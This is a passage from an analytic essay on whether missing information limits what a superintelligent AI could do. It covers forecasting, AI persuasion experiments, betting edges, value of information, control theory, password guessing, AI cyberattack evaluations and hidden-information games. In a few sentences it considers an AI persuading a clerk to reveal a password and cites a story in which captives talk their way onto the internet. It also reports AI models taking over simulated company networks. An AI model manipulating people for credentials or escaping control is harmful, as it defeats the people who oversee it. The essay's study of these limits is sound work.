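A persuader can also correct course after each reply, so he doesn't have to predict the whole conversation in advance. If each collision on a billiards table multiplied an error by ten, locating the balls to within a hundredth of a millimetre would be enough to predict one or two collisions very well, but after four the error would be ten centimetres. A player who had to plan the whole game before the first shot would fail, however intelligent he was. But if he could look at the table again before each shot, he would only have to predict a collision or two at a time.

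*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on supposed limits to machine intelligence, argues that an agent can often change a problem instead of solving it as given. It quotes a remark ascribed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A small push has large effects in an unstable system, which makes forecasting harder but is useful to anyone who can push and then watch what happens. Heninger and Johnson's argument is stronger against what they call precise, long-term control, because errors have more time to grow between observations.

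### The claim that people are already near the ceiling

Some writers go further than Heninger and Johnson and argue that people have little room left to improve.

François Chollet, who designs tests of AI systems, made this argument in a series of posts in March 2026. Noahpinion, the economics blog that proposed the idea of cloud laws, quotes them at length. Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". In his view, making a mind more intelligent is more like making a ball rounder than building a tower higher, because a nearly round ball can't be made much rounder. He grants that even clever people are not quite at the bound, and that machines will think faster and have unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these benefits from external tools.

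The first part of his claim is sound, since even the best learner needed 30 observations to settle on one of a billion hypotheses. But a learner can be subject to this limit and still be far from it, as was the one that needed about 2,000 observations.

Noah Smith, who writes the blog, had suggested something similar a year earlier. He observed that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao sounds like any fairly clever man when the topic is where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody can choose a restaurant much better than thoughtful people already do. This could be true, but it is hard to test because a listener might not recognise a better recommendation.

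In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should treat AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. They think AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess, on relatively few real tasks. They argue that on many others the irreducible error is high and people are "essentially near that limit".

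They then predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expect this particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams use simple automated tools. In a passage that a reader quotes on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

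### How much better some forecasters are than others

This conflicts with Sotala's earlier point that prediction can have limits without people being near them. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events. Its best performers, who became known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other forecasters predicted events 100 days away.

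Everybody in the tournament could read the same newspapers, so the ordinary forecasters must have been much less accurate than public information allowed. The superforecasters didn't seem to need a vast amount of extra work. Some spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions, so Sotala doubts that they considered many more factors than the other forecasters did.

Sotala also argues that the superforecasters had room to improve. Forecasters did better when the organisers put them into teams, where they could share information. Psychological research suggests that a person imagining how events will unfold can handle only about three causes and six steps at once. Sotala describes a superforecaster who had to judge whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in November 2014. The forecaster listed considerations on both sides, such as the country's large financial reserves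 and its rising social spending, then wrote that the question "felt no-ish, 80%". He was right, but he had no explicit model of how those causes interacted, so he had nothing to inspect and correct afterwards. A machine with a larger working memory might build such a model.

This last step is speculation about machines. The evidence about people is firmer, but Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of it, because they compare AI with trained people and teams. Superforecasters would still beat everyone else even if training and teamwork had left no room for further improvement.

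Another of Sotala's sources suggests a reason to be careful about inferring the limits of prediction from human performance. The psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants did well, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers did badly. Sotala stresses the role of feedback: a weather forecaster faces the same task every day and learns by the next evening whether she was right, while a parole officer has no such routine. Experts in a field may therefore do little better than beginners either because nothing more can be known or because nobody has had the chance to learn more.

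### What would count as a better forecaster

Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better. Suppose the evidence supports a probability p and a forecaster says q. Her expected score is then

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the irreducible error for this measure, and only the second depends on the forecaster. If the evidence supports 70% and she says 70%, she expects a score of 0.21. Another forecaster who says 60% expects 0.22. His error of ten percentage points accounts for only about a twentieth of his expected score, so a small difference between scores can reflect a large difference in judgement.

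The better forecaster's lead also takes a long time to show up. On any one question, there is a 30% chance that the event doesn't happen and the forecaster who said 60% gets the better score. By my calculation, the better forecaster's lead would need about 340 independent questions of this kind to reach twice its standard error. Elections alone would take a long time to supply that many, and those held on the same day are not independent, because the polls may all be wrong in the same direction.

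A good record doesn't prove that a forecaster has reached the limit either. Suppose a team says 70% on 100 questions and the event happens in exactly 70 of them. A better reasoner might still notice, from the same newspapers, that half of the questions deserved 90% and the other half 50%. That would lower the expected score from 0.21 to 0.17, so more careful reading could have removed 0.04 of the team's error.

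The terms of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore matter. They were writing about trained people, so an AI system that beats the average entrant in a forecasting contest does not contradict them. A system that beats the best individuals contradicts part of their claim, but not the part about teams with tools, where they were most confident. The questions also have to be about geopolitical events, because a system could do well in a mixed contest by predicting share prices well. And a system that can see the crowd's current forecast can match the crowd by copying it.

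*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, lists the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have already disproved or soon will. Smith listed forecasting, mathematics and coding as areas where AI had become much better within a year. Rapid improvement makes the prediction about forecasting more likely to fail, but a system can also improve rapidly and then stop at human level. Only a lasting lead over well-equipped human teams would show that the limit is higher.

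### Nineteen thousand conversations

The evidence on persuasion is more direct. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a person or an AI system, chosen at random, and participants were not told which. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those after a chat about something other than politics.

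The human persuaders had a good chance to do well. One group had advanced through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
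|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, coached | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points. The coaching tool let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but this could have been chance. When the researchers estimated an effect for each human persuader separately, nobody convincingly beat the AI.

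In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

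These results are evidence against the general idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion. They don't settle the exact prediction, because changing one's mind about a policy is not an action, and giving 21 pence to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's own interests. The human persuaders also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, so the experiments did not test teams or simple tools.

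The results for the slowed-down AI give some support to Chollet. With the same number of words and the same time, it did no better than the best people, as we would expect if both were close to the limit of what can be done in 50 words. But both could also have been equally far from that limit, since the debaters had just spent eight hours studying how the AI argued, which could also explain the result. Chollet treats speed as separate from intelligence, but speed accounted for the AI's entire advantage here. People could not make up for it with practice, and it is not obvious which external tool, other than an AI, would let a debater write 294 good words in a second.

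Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. This fits Heninger and Johnson's doubts about long-term control better than it fits the idea that an AI could persuade anyone of anything, though an AI that talks to the same person every week might maintain its effect. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend or a trusted doctor might do better than either the debaters or the AI.

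### What an edge of one percentage point is worth

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting, and a superintelligence could be only very slightly more accurate than a good team, that gain in accuracy could add up to a large advantage if the forecaster can use it many times.

Take a bettor who wins 51% of her bets at even money. If she stakes everything each time, she will soon lose it all. Under a rule that John Kelly published in 1956, her money grows fastest in the long run if she stakes a share equal to the difference between her chances of winning and losing, which is 2%. A win then multiplies her money by 1.02 and a loss by 0.98, so the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

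0.51 × ln(1.02) + 0.49 × ln(0.98) ≈ 0.0002

Over 10,000 bets this adds up to 2, and her money typically grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A bettor who wins only half the time does best not to bet. If he wrongly believes he has her edge and stakes 2% each time, he typically ends with about a seventh of what he had.

Counting bits gives the same result. By the entropy formula, a guess that is right 51% of the time carries 0.000289 bits about an even-money bet. Ten thousand such guesses carry 2.89 bits, and the bettor's money typically doubles once for every bit. Just above 50%, small gains in accuracy make a large difference. At 52%, with stakes of 4%, 10,000 bets typically multiply the bettor's money by about 3,000.

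*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives similar examples. An athlete can win a race by a fraction of a second. An investor who beats the market by 1% every year can make a billionaire's fortune. In chess, the program Komodo's 2016 rating and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating imply that Komodo would win about 94% of their games (counting a draw as half a win) and would have about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

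The chance of failure also grows with the length of a plan. If each step goes right 99% of the time, a plan can have about ten steps before its chance of failure reaches 10%. If each step goes right 99.9% of the time, it can have about 105 steps. On a test of single steps, the better planner would score less than one percentage point higher.

These gains depend on conditions that often don't hold. A fee of 2% of each stake would wipe out the bettor's whole advantage. People who lose to her repeatedly will change their prices or stop accepting her bets. Even under ideal conditions, she has about a one in six chance of finishing the 10,000 bets with less than she started with. A government that has to decide whether a neighbour is about to invade makes that decision only once, and a 51% chance of being right is hardly better than tossing a coin.

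## What one missing fact is worth to someone who must act

A missing fact matters to someone who must act only if learning it could change their choice. A government that will mobilise its army whatever its analysts say, for example, gains nothing from a better forecast of an invasion. Decision theorists measure a fact's worth by its value of information, which is how much learning it before choosing improves the expected outcome.

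### Facts that change a choice

Suppose the engineer has narrowed the fault down to two equally likely sites, and digging up a site costs £10,000. If she picks one at random, she will have to dig again half of the time, so she expects to spend £15,000. A test that identifies the faulty site would bring this down to £10,000, so it is worth £5,000 to her. If the sites are so close together that one hole exposes both, the test still supplies one bit, but it is worth nothing. In general,

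value of information = average over the answers of (best expected outcome given the answer) − best expected outcome without an answer

If the same action is best whatever the answer, the two terms are equal and the value is zero.

The doctor's blood marker carries about half a bit of information about whether bacteria or a virus caused a cough. Of every 1,000 patients, 400 have a low reading, and 40 of those 400 have bacterial infections. Suppose that leaving a bacterial infection untreated does twenty times as much harm as giving an unneeded antibiotic. Treating all 400 then does 360 units of harm, and treating none does 800. The doctor should therefore prescribe antibiotics whatever the reading, so the marker is worthless to her. If an untreated infection is only three times as harmful as an unneeded antibiotic, she should leave the low group untreated, which does 120 units of harm instead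 of 360. The marker provides the same amount of information in both cases, but in the second it prevents 240 units of harm per 1,000 patients.

A more capable reasoner may get more value from the same fact because it thinks of an action nobody else had considered. It may also judge better which facts are worth paying for. If the engineer were wrongly 99% sure of one site, she would value the test at only £100 (a 1% chance of saving £10,000), so she would refuse to pay £500 for a test that is really worth £5,000.

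### How much control one bit can give

The researcher John Wentworth asked more generally how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. He uses "optimization" to mean steering the world towards a chosen outcome. An agent performs one bit of optimization when it can put the world into whichever half of the possible outcomes it wants.

A staircase has a switch at each end, and its light is on when exactly one switch is up. A man at the bottom can see neither the light nor the upper switch, which is equally likely to be up or down. Whatever he does with his own switch, the light has a 50% chance of being on. If somebody tells him the position of the upper switch, he can turn the light on or off as he likes, so one bit of observation gives him one bit of control.

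To measure this in general, Wentworth imagines giving the agent a goal at random. He then asks how much an onlooker who sees only the outcome could learn about the goal. With G for the goal and Y for the outcome,

bits of optimization = the largest I(G; Y) that any way of acting can achieve

The light gives one bit of information about the man's goal ("on" or "off") if he knows the position of the upper switch, and none if he doesn't.

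Wentworth first conjectured that observing N more bits could add at most N bits of optimization. The staircase light fits this rule, but he soon found a counterexample.

Suppose a 50-bit password protects a display with a million pixels, each of which can be black or white. An agent submits a picture and one guess at the password. If the guess is right, the picture appears. Otherwise the display stays blank. An agent who knows the password can show any picture, which amounts to about a million bits of optimization. An agent who doesn't know it has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing it, and so achieves on average only

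2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000009 bits

or about a billionth of a bit. Learning 50 bits has added almost a million bits of optimization, or about 20,000 for each bit learned.

Observing a single bit can add many bits of optimization. Suppose a machine accepts a number with 1,001 binary digits and displays it if the last digit matches a hidden bit, but displays zero otherwise. An agent who has seen the hidden bit can match it and choose the other 1,000 digits freely, for about 1,000 bits of optimization. An agent who hasn't seen it must guess, so half of its numbers fail to appear, which leaves about 500 bits on average. Seeing the one bit therefore doubles what the agent can achieve. If the numbers had two million digits, seeing it would add about a million bits.

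One bit can therefore add any amount of optimization, but it can't multiply it by much more than two. An agent who cannot see a fifty-fifty fact can always guess it and then act as an informed agent would. The guess will be right half of the time. The onlooker may not know when it was right, but this uncertainty costs at most one bit. The guesser therefore achieves at least half as much as the informed agent, minus one bit, which means that

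informed agent's bits ≤ 2 × uninformed agent's bits + 2

The added 2 covers cases like the staircase light, where control rises from zero to one bit. With n missing bits, the factor of 2 becomes 2ⁿ, so fifty bits can multiply an agent's control by about a quadrillion.

### Where the world works like a lock

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) takes up Wentworth's question by imagining the world as a single tape of bits. If the first part of an agent's action matches some bits it has observed, the rest of the action is copied to the part of the tape the agent wants to change. The rest can be of any length, so observing a few bits can let the agent set any number of others.

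Real locks work in the same way. A bank password gives a thief control of an account because of work that other people did earlier. Customers put money in the bank, and the bank set up its computers to accept instructions from whoever types the password. The same 50 bits typed into a pocket calculator would achieve nothing.

The thief also has to know how the bank works. A full list of which bits on the tape move where is longer than the message the agent copies, so an agent that had to learn the whole list would need to know more bits than it could control. But if the bits follow a regular rule, a short description such as "copy everything after the password" is enough.

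The laws of nature are also regular, so a short fact about them can be useful repeatedly. Naming one catalyst out of 4,096 candidates takes only 12 bits, and the right catalyst lets a factory make ammonia for fertiliser by the tonne. But in most of the world, short signals don't seem to trigger large effects. If they did, people would occasionally move mountains by stumbling on the right phrase or gesture.

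Ignorance of some of the rules also limits long plans. Suppose the tape has N bits, an unknown share u of its rules each alter one bit at random, and the agent starts with n₀ bits it can rely on. After t rules have acted, it can still rely on about

n₀ × e^(−ut/N)

of them. A password that works today may therefore be useless for a plan that needs the rest of the tape to stay as it was.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

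Control theorists study how a controller, meaning any person or device that acts on a system, can keep the system in a desired state. In this field, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a result that looks very much like Wentworth's conjecture. If X is the system's initial state, X′ its final state and C the controller's action, then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C)

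The left-hand side is the reduction in entropy, or how much more predictable the system has become. B is the greatest reduction a controller could achieve without observing the system. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the initial state and the action. Touchette and Lloyd call feedback "essentially a zero sum game" because each bit a controller gathers can reduce the entropy by at most one bit beyond B.

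Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a button reverses it. Pressing the button without looking leaves the chance that the lamp is on at 50%, so B is zero. A controller that can see the lamp presses the button only if the lamp is on, so the lamp always ends up off. This uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd (2001), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also consider a sensor that sometimes misreads the state. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, it supplies 0.919 bits of information, as Shannon's telegraph channel does, and the controller removes the same amount of entropy.

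A blind controller can do better with a more powerful action. If it has a master switch that turns the lamp off whatever its state, it can remove the whole bit without looking, so the theorem has to include B.

The proof is short. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, identifies the key step. Consider only the occasions when the controller takes one particular action. On these occasions it does the same as a blind controller that always takes that action, except that it faces a narrower range of initial states. It can therefore reduce the entropy that remains by at most B. Averaging over all the actions gives

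H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − B

The first inequality holds because knowing the action cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the final state. Subtracting both ends from H(X) gives the theorem, since H(X) − H(X | C) is the mutual information.

In a chaotic system, B can be negative. If errors double at every step whatever the controller does, the entropy under a blind controller rises by at least one bit per step. To hold the system steady, a controller must gather at least one new bit per step. The billiards player had to look at the table again before each shot for a similar reason.

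The theorem gives only a minimum for the information a controller needs, and the controller may use far more. *Proof Explained* has an example in which the controller guesses a hidden string of five binary digits. If the guess is right, the string becomes 00000; otherwise it stays the same. A controller that sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the fifth reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. A blind controller can remove at most 1 bit, so the theorem implies that this one used at least 1.17 bits of information, but it used four.

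### Why the password does not break the theorem

Wentworth's question is about how many outcomes the agent can choose between, while Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is about how predictable the outcome is. An agent without the password almost always leaves the display blank, which is very predictable. An agent who knows the password and always shows the same picture also produces a predictable display. The password gives the second agent a million bits of choice but hardly changes how predictable the display is.

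The theorem's limit can also be loose, because B is the most entropy a blind controller could remove from any distribution of initial states. Suppose the display starts with random black and white dots, and the right password replaces them with the agent's picture. Knowing the 50-bit password now lets the agent remove a million bits of entropy. The theorem allows this because one possible distribution has random dots but always the same password. A blind controller that always enters that password removes the million bits, so B is at least a million bits. The theorem therefore sets no useful limit on how much learning the password helps someone who doesn't know it.

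According to *Proof Explained*, the theorem would be false if both controllers had to start from the same distribution. In another of its examples, a wrong guess at a five-digit binary string replaces it with one of the 31 strings other than 00000, chosen at random. Suppose the hidden string is equally likely to be 11111 or 11110. A controller that sees the string always guesses right and reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind controller guesses right half the time, and the entropy rises to about 3.5 bits. One bit of information therefore changes the final entropy by about 3.5 bits.

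Neither measure shows whether the outcome is good. A lamp that is always off is perfectly predictable but no use to someone who wants to read. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with suggesting a way to extend the theorem to more general costs. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes another of Wentworth's ideas, which turns any set of preferences into a probability distribution. Getting better outcomes on average is then equivalent to making them match that distribution more closely in a certain sense. For a particular decision, the value of information is usually easier to interpret, because it is in the same units as whatever the agent cares about.

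### What guessing costs

An agent who lacks a fact can sometimes try every possibility. If n bits are missing, there are 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. The right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, so the average number of tries is

(2ⁿ + 1) / 2

Each further missing bit roughly doubles this number. A guesser who is 1,000 times faster makes up for only about ten missing bits (log₂ 1,000).

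| Missing bits | Average time at a million tries a second | Average time at a billion tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| 40 | 6 days | 9 minutes |
| 50 | 18 years | 6.5 days |
| 60 | 18,000 years | 18 years |

These times apply only if the agent can check its guesses as fast as it makes them. It may be able to do that with a stolen file on its own computer, but a bank may block a card after three wrong PINs. A thief who knows nothing about a random four-digit PIN then has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, however fast he thinks.

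The doubling also assumes that a wrong guess rules out only one possibility. If a lock clicked after each correct binary digit, a guesser could work out a 50-bit password in at most 50 tries instead of an average of 560 trillion. Lock designers try to avoid giving such clues, but they are common in nature. For example, a chemist who finds that one catalyst works slightly can try similar materials next. A better reasoner may notice clues that others miss, which can help far more than guessing faster.

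Knowing which passwords people tend to choose helps too. If half of all users chose from the same 1,000 passwords, a guesser with that list would succeed half the time within 1,000 tries. The count of fifty missing bits was accurate only for a password chosen at random.

Intelligence helps little in guessing a truly random fifty-bit password when there are no clues. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person makes up for about twenty of the missing bits, which leaves about thirty. A clerk who has the password written down would get in on the first try.

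But the machine could also look for the slip of paper. The password is missing from the machine's data, but somebody else knows it. The plot of Yudkowsky's story depends on this possibility, since the humans get internet access by talking the aliens into it. A machine that persuaded the clerk to reveal the password would avoid hundreds of trillions of guesses, even if it were no faster than he is. It would first have to work out that the password was worth having and that the clerk had it.

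## Locating what is hidden: vulnerable computers, submarines and missile launchers

Many missing facts are about where something is. For example, a thief who hopes to persuade a clerk to reveal a password first has to find the clerk. Some searches of this kind are observation-limited and others are computation-limited, and computer security has a clear example of each.

### A flaw in the code and the machines that run it

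A program's code may contain a mistake that lets an outsider take control of any computer running the program. Finding the mistake is computation-limited, because someone who can read the code has all the information needed. An attacker also has to find out which computers run the program, and this task is observation-limited because the code doesn't contain that information. Each computer has to be located separately, whereas a single mistake affects every copy of the program.

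AI models became much better at the work on code in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic had given to selected organisations that April. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* quotes AISI's finding that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

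AISI also built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also took over a second simulated network, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts.

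Mythos Preview kept improving with more computation up to 100 million tokens, the largest budget AISI tried, as we would expect in a computation-limited task. But the older model GPT-4o stopped improving well before 10 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), so extra computation is of little use to a model that is too weak.

These tests left out the search for a target, because AISI placed the model on the network at the start. The model also faced few defences. Quinn reports in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that AISI could not tell from its first tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

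Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, also distinguishes between finding an unknown flaw and turning a known flaw into a working attack. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of turning known flaws into attacks, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in model usage for the search, so the organisations may have found more flaws partly because they were looking harder.

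The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already searched it with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Few flaws may have been left, or the rest may have been too hard for this model to find as well. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This is partly because it can often check a suspected flaw by building an attack and trying it.

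### Four billion addresses and eighteen quintillion

Every computer on the internet needs an address to receive messages. The older address system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion (2³²) addresses. A scanner that tries a million a second can go through all of them in about 72 minutes, so an attacker can find the vulnerable machines that answer without knowing their addresses in advance.

Engineers introduced a newer address range, IPv6, because the old one was too small. A standard IPv6 subnet, the block of addresses for a single local network, holds 2⁶⁴ addresses, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The same scanner would take about 585,000 years to try them all. If the subnet contained 1,000 machines at random addresses, finding the first would take 584 years on average. Thinking faster would not help much, because the network has to carry a message for each guess.

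Gont and Chown (2016), in *Network Reconnaissance in IPv6 Networks*, a report for the body that sets internet standards, agree that nobody could search a whole subnet this way. But they also collected measurements made between 2008 and 2013 of how people had numbered their machines. Only about 6% of web servers and fewer than 1% of mail servers had random addresses. Most had low numbers, which administrators choose because they are easy to remember. Gont and Chown estimate that such habits can reduce the search from 64 bits to 16 or even 8. With 16 bits, the scanner needs less than a tenth of a second.

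About 70% of ordinary users' devices had random addresses chosen by their software, which typically picks a new one every day. In one day the scanner could try 86 billion addresses, about one in every 210 million in the subnet. But many of these devices also kept a permanent address, which could be easier to guess.

Random numbering therefore removes a clever guesser's advantage over a simple one, but a machine can still be found. A public web server's address has to be available to visitors, and other computers may log the addresses that contact them. Some devices kept the same random number on every network, so anyone who had seen it once could recognise the device elsewhere. A searcher can exploit these weaknesses only by obtaining the records.

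The measurements are now old, and Gont and Chown already expected some of the patterns to become rarer as software changed. A software update can take away the advantage of a searcher who relies on such patterns, even if the searcher reasons as well as before.

### The hide-and-seek game

Suppose a man hides a parcel in one of 100 lockers and a searcher has time to open five. If he picks the locker with a fair hundred-sided die, each locker is equally likely to contain the parcel, so she has a 5% chance of finding it whichever five she opens. With N places and k looks,

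P(found) = k / N

This is true for every searcher, including a superintelligence. The searcher can guarantee the same 5% by choosing her five lockers at random, however cunning the man is. Both can play perfectly just by rolling a die, so a better reasoner would have no advantage on either side.

People who choose without a die tend to have habits. Suppose the man uses one of ten favourite lockers half of the time. A searcher who knows this opens five of the ten and finds the parcel 25% of the time. In general, if she can open k lockers, her best chance of finding the parcel is the sum of the k largest probabilities with which he uses each locker. But she can learn his favourites only from evidence, such as records of where he hid earlier parcels. A more capable searcher might recognise the habit after fewer parcels.

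Like the saboteur in the cable network, the man may avoid the places where he expects her to look, and she may then anticipate this. Whoever understands the other better has the advantage in this contest. He can end it at any time by going back to the die, because knowing exactly how he chooses would not help her predict the result.

A searcher can also use physical traces, such as fresh scratches on a lock, or a device that lets her check more lockers in the same time. Choosing a locker by rolling a die does not protect the man against either. He would have to avoid leaving scratches, or wrap the parcel in something that blocks the device.

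### Games in which the hidden pieces have to move

Board games with hidden pieces show how much skill can matter when a hider cannot simply choose at random. In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces of various ranks and try to capture the other's flag. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* explains that a player learns the rank of an opposing piece only when it meets one of her own. There are about 10³³ possible starting arrangements, so each player initially lacks up to 110 bits about the other side, more than twice as many as in the fifty-bit password.

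In 2022 the AI company DeepMind reported that its program DeepNash had won 42 of 50 games of Stratego against top human players. sanxiyn (2022) shared the result in *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game*, and readers discussed whether the hidden ranks of the pieces limit how often even a perfect player can win. The AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a reasonably strong player who took big risks could beat a perfect one 10–20% of the time. sanxiyn, who plays Stratego, replied that the game is mostly skill and novices can't beat experts, but thought experts could sometimes beat a perfect player.

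*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) then reported a program that plays far better than any human and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. According to a listener's notes on a lecture by Sokota, published under the same title, the program won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against the best human player. This is compatible with Christiano's guess, because someone with a 15% chance of winning each game would win at most one of 20 games about 18% of the time.

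Skill still matters in Stratego because the pieces have to move and fight, which gives away information about them. Suppose an unknown piece is equally likely to be strong or weak. In a certain position, the opponent attacks with a strong piece 60% of the time and bluffs with a weak one 20% of the time. If the piece attacks, the probability that it is strong rises to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

A player who overlooks this still thinks the chance is 50%. The opponent could make his attacks uninformative by bluffing with weak pieces as often as he attacks with strong ones, but then he would lose many weak pieces. In the locker game he could hide his choice without losing anything, but here he has to decide how many pieces to risk for concealment. The right amount of bluffing is hard to calculate, so a better reasoner can gain both by hiding its own pieces well and by working out what the other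 side's pieces are.

Sokota's program learned by playing against itself. It seems to use one neural network to estimate which hidden pieces are where. It then plays out possible continuations from several such guesses and averages the results to decide how good a move is.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength and 16 of 20 against the top-ranked human. It keeps a complete list of the positions that fit everything it has seen, usually up to a million, and examines a random sample of a few hundred in detail before each move. The top-ranked human received the same kind of observations but could not have kept such a list in his head.

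More thinking time made Obscuro stronger, but the gains shrank as the time increased. With an eighth of a second per move, it scored 56.4% against a copy that had half as long. With sixteen seconds, it scored 52.3% against a copy that had eight. Hidden information may not be the reason, since Zhang and Sandholm note that programs for ordinary chess show the same pattern.

Obscuro also had to limit its randomness. It chose at random among at most three promising moves, and only when it estimated that this was safe. It scored 70.2% against a version that randomised more freely. All lockers are equally good places for a parcel, but most chess moves are bad, so a player who randomises too freely will make too many bad moves.

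Hidden information still seems to leave the weaker side a chance. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that their program beat the two strongest human players of another game with hidden information by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It lost about a quarter of its games against one and more than a third against the other, yet it came first in all ten weekly rankings of the public ladder it played on. The losses could also mean that the program can still be improved.

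### More sensors and better analysis

A searcher may do better because she has more data or because she makes better use of the same data. Only the second is a cognitive advantage, but reports that AI has made something easier to find often don't distinguish between the two.

Suppose the woman looking for the parcel gets a scanner that marks the right locker 90% of the time and each empty locker 10% of the time. It marks about eleven lockers on average. If she opens five of the marked lockers, she finds the parcel about 45% of the time, compared with 5% without the scanner.

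| What she has | Chance of finding the parcel |
|---|---|
| No scanner | 5% |
| One scanner | about 45% |
| The same scanner, with false marks halved by a better analyst | about 75% |
| Two scanners that make independent mistakes | about 85% |

In this example, a better analyst helps nearly as much as a second scanner. But no analyst can tell an empty locker from a full one if the two scans are identical.

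*Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that intelligence agencies now depend more on analysis than they used to, because information that was hard to get after the Cold War is now easy to get but takes a lot of work to interpret. The paper describes how the investigative group Bellingcat identified the Russian agents who had poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020. The investigators compared leaked telephone records and flight records with Navalny's memories of his travels. They had no secret source or spy satellite, but they could not have done it without the leaked records.

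In the war in Ukraine, civilians served as additional sensors. By one estimate, 260,000 Ukrainians used a government app in the first month of the invasion to report where they had seen Russian forces. Ukrainian soldiers also looked up shops near places they wanted to know about and phoned the owners to ask what they could see. Thinking of this took some ingenuity, but the information came from people who could see the area.

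According to CSIS, Israeli intelligence had the relevant data before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 but misinterpreted them. It had obtained a copy of the attack plan at least a year earlier. Months before the attack, an analyst reported that a Hamas training exercise matched the plan, and a separate unit assigned to challenge the usual assumptions gave four warnings. CSIS blames the failure on people's tendency to fit new information to what they already believe.

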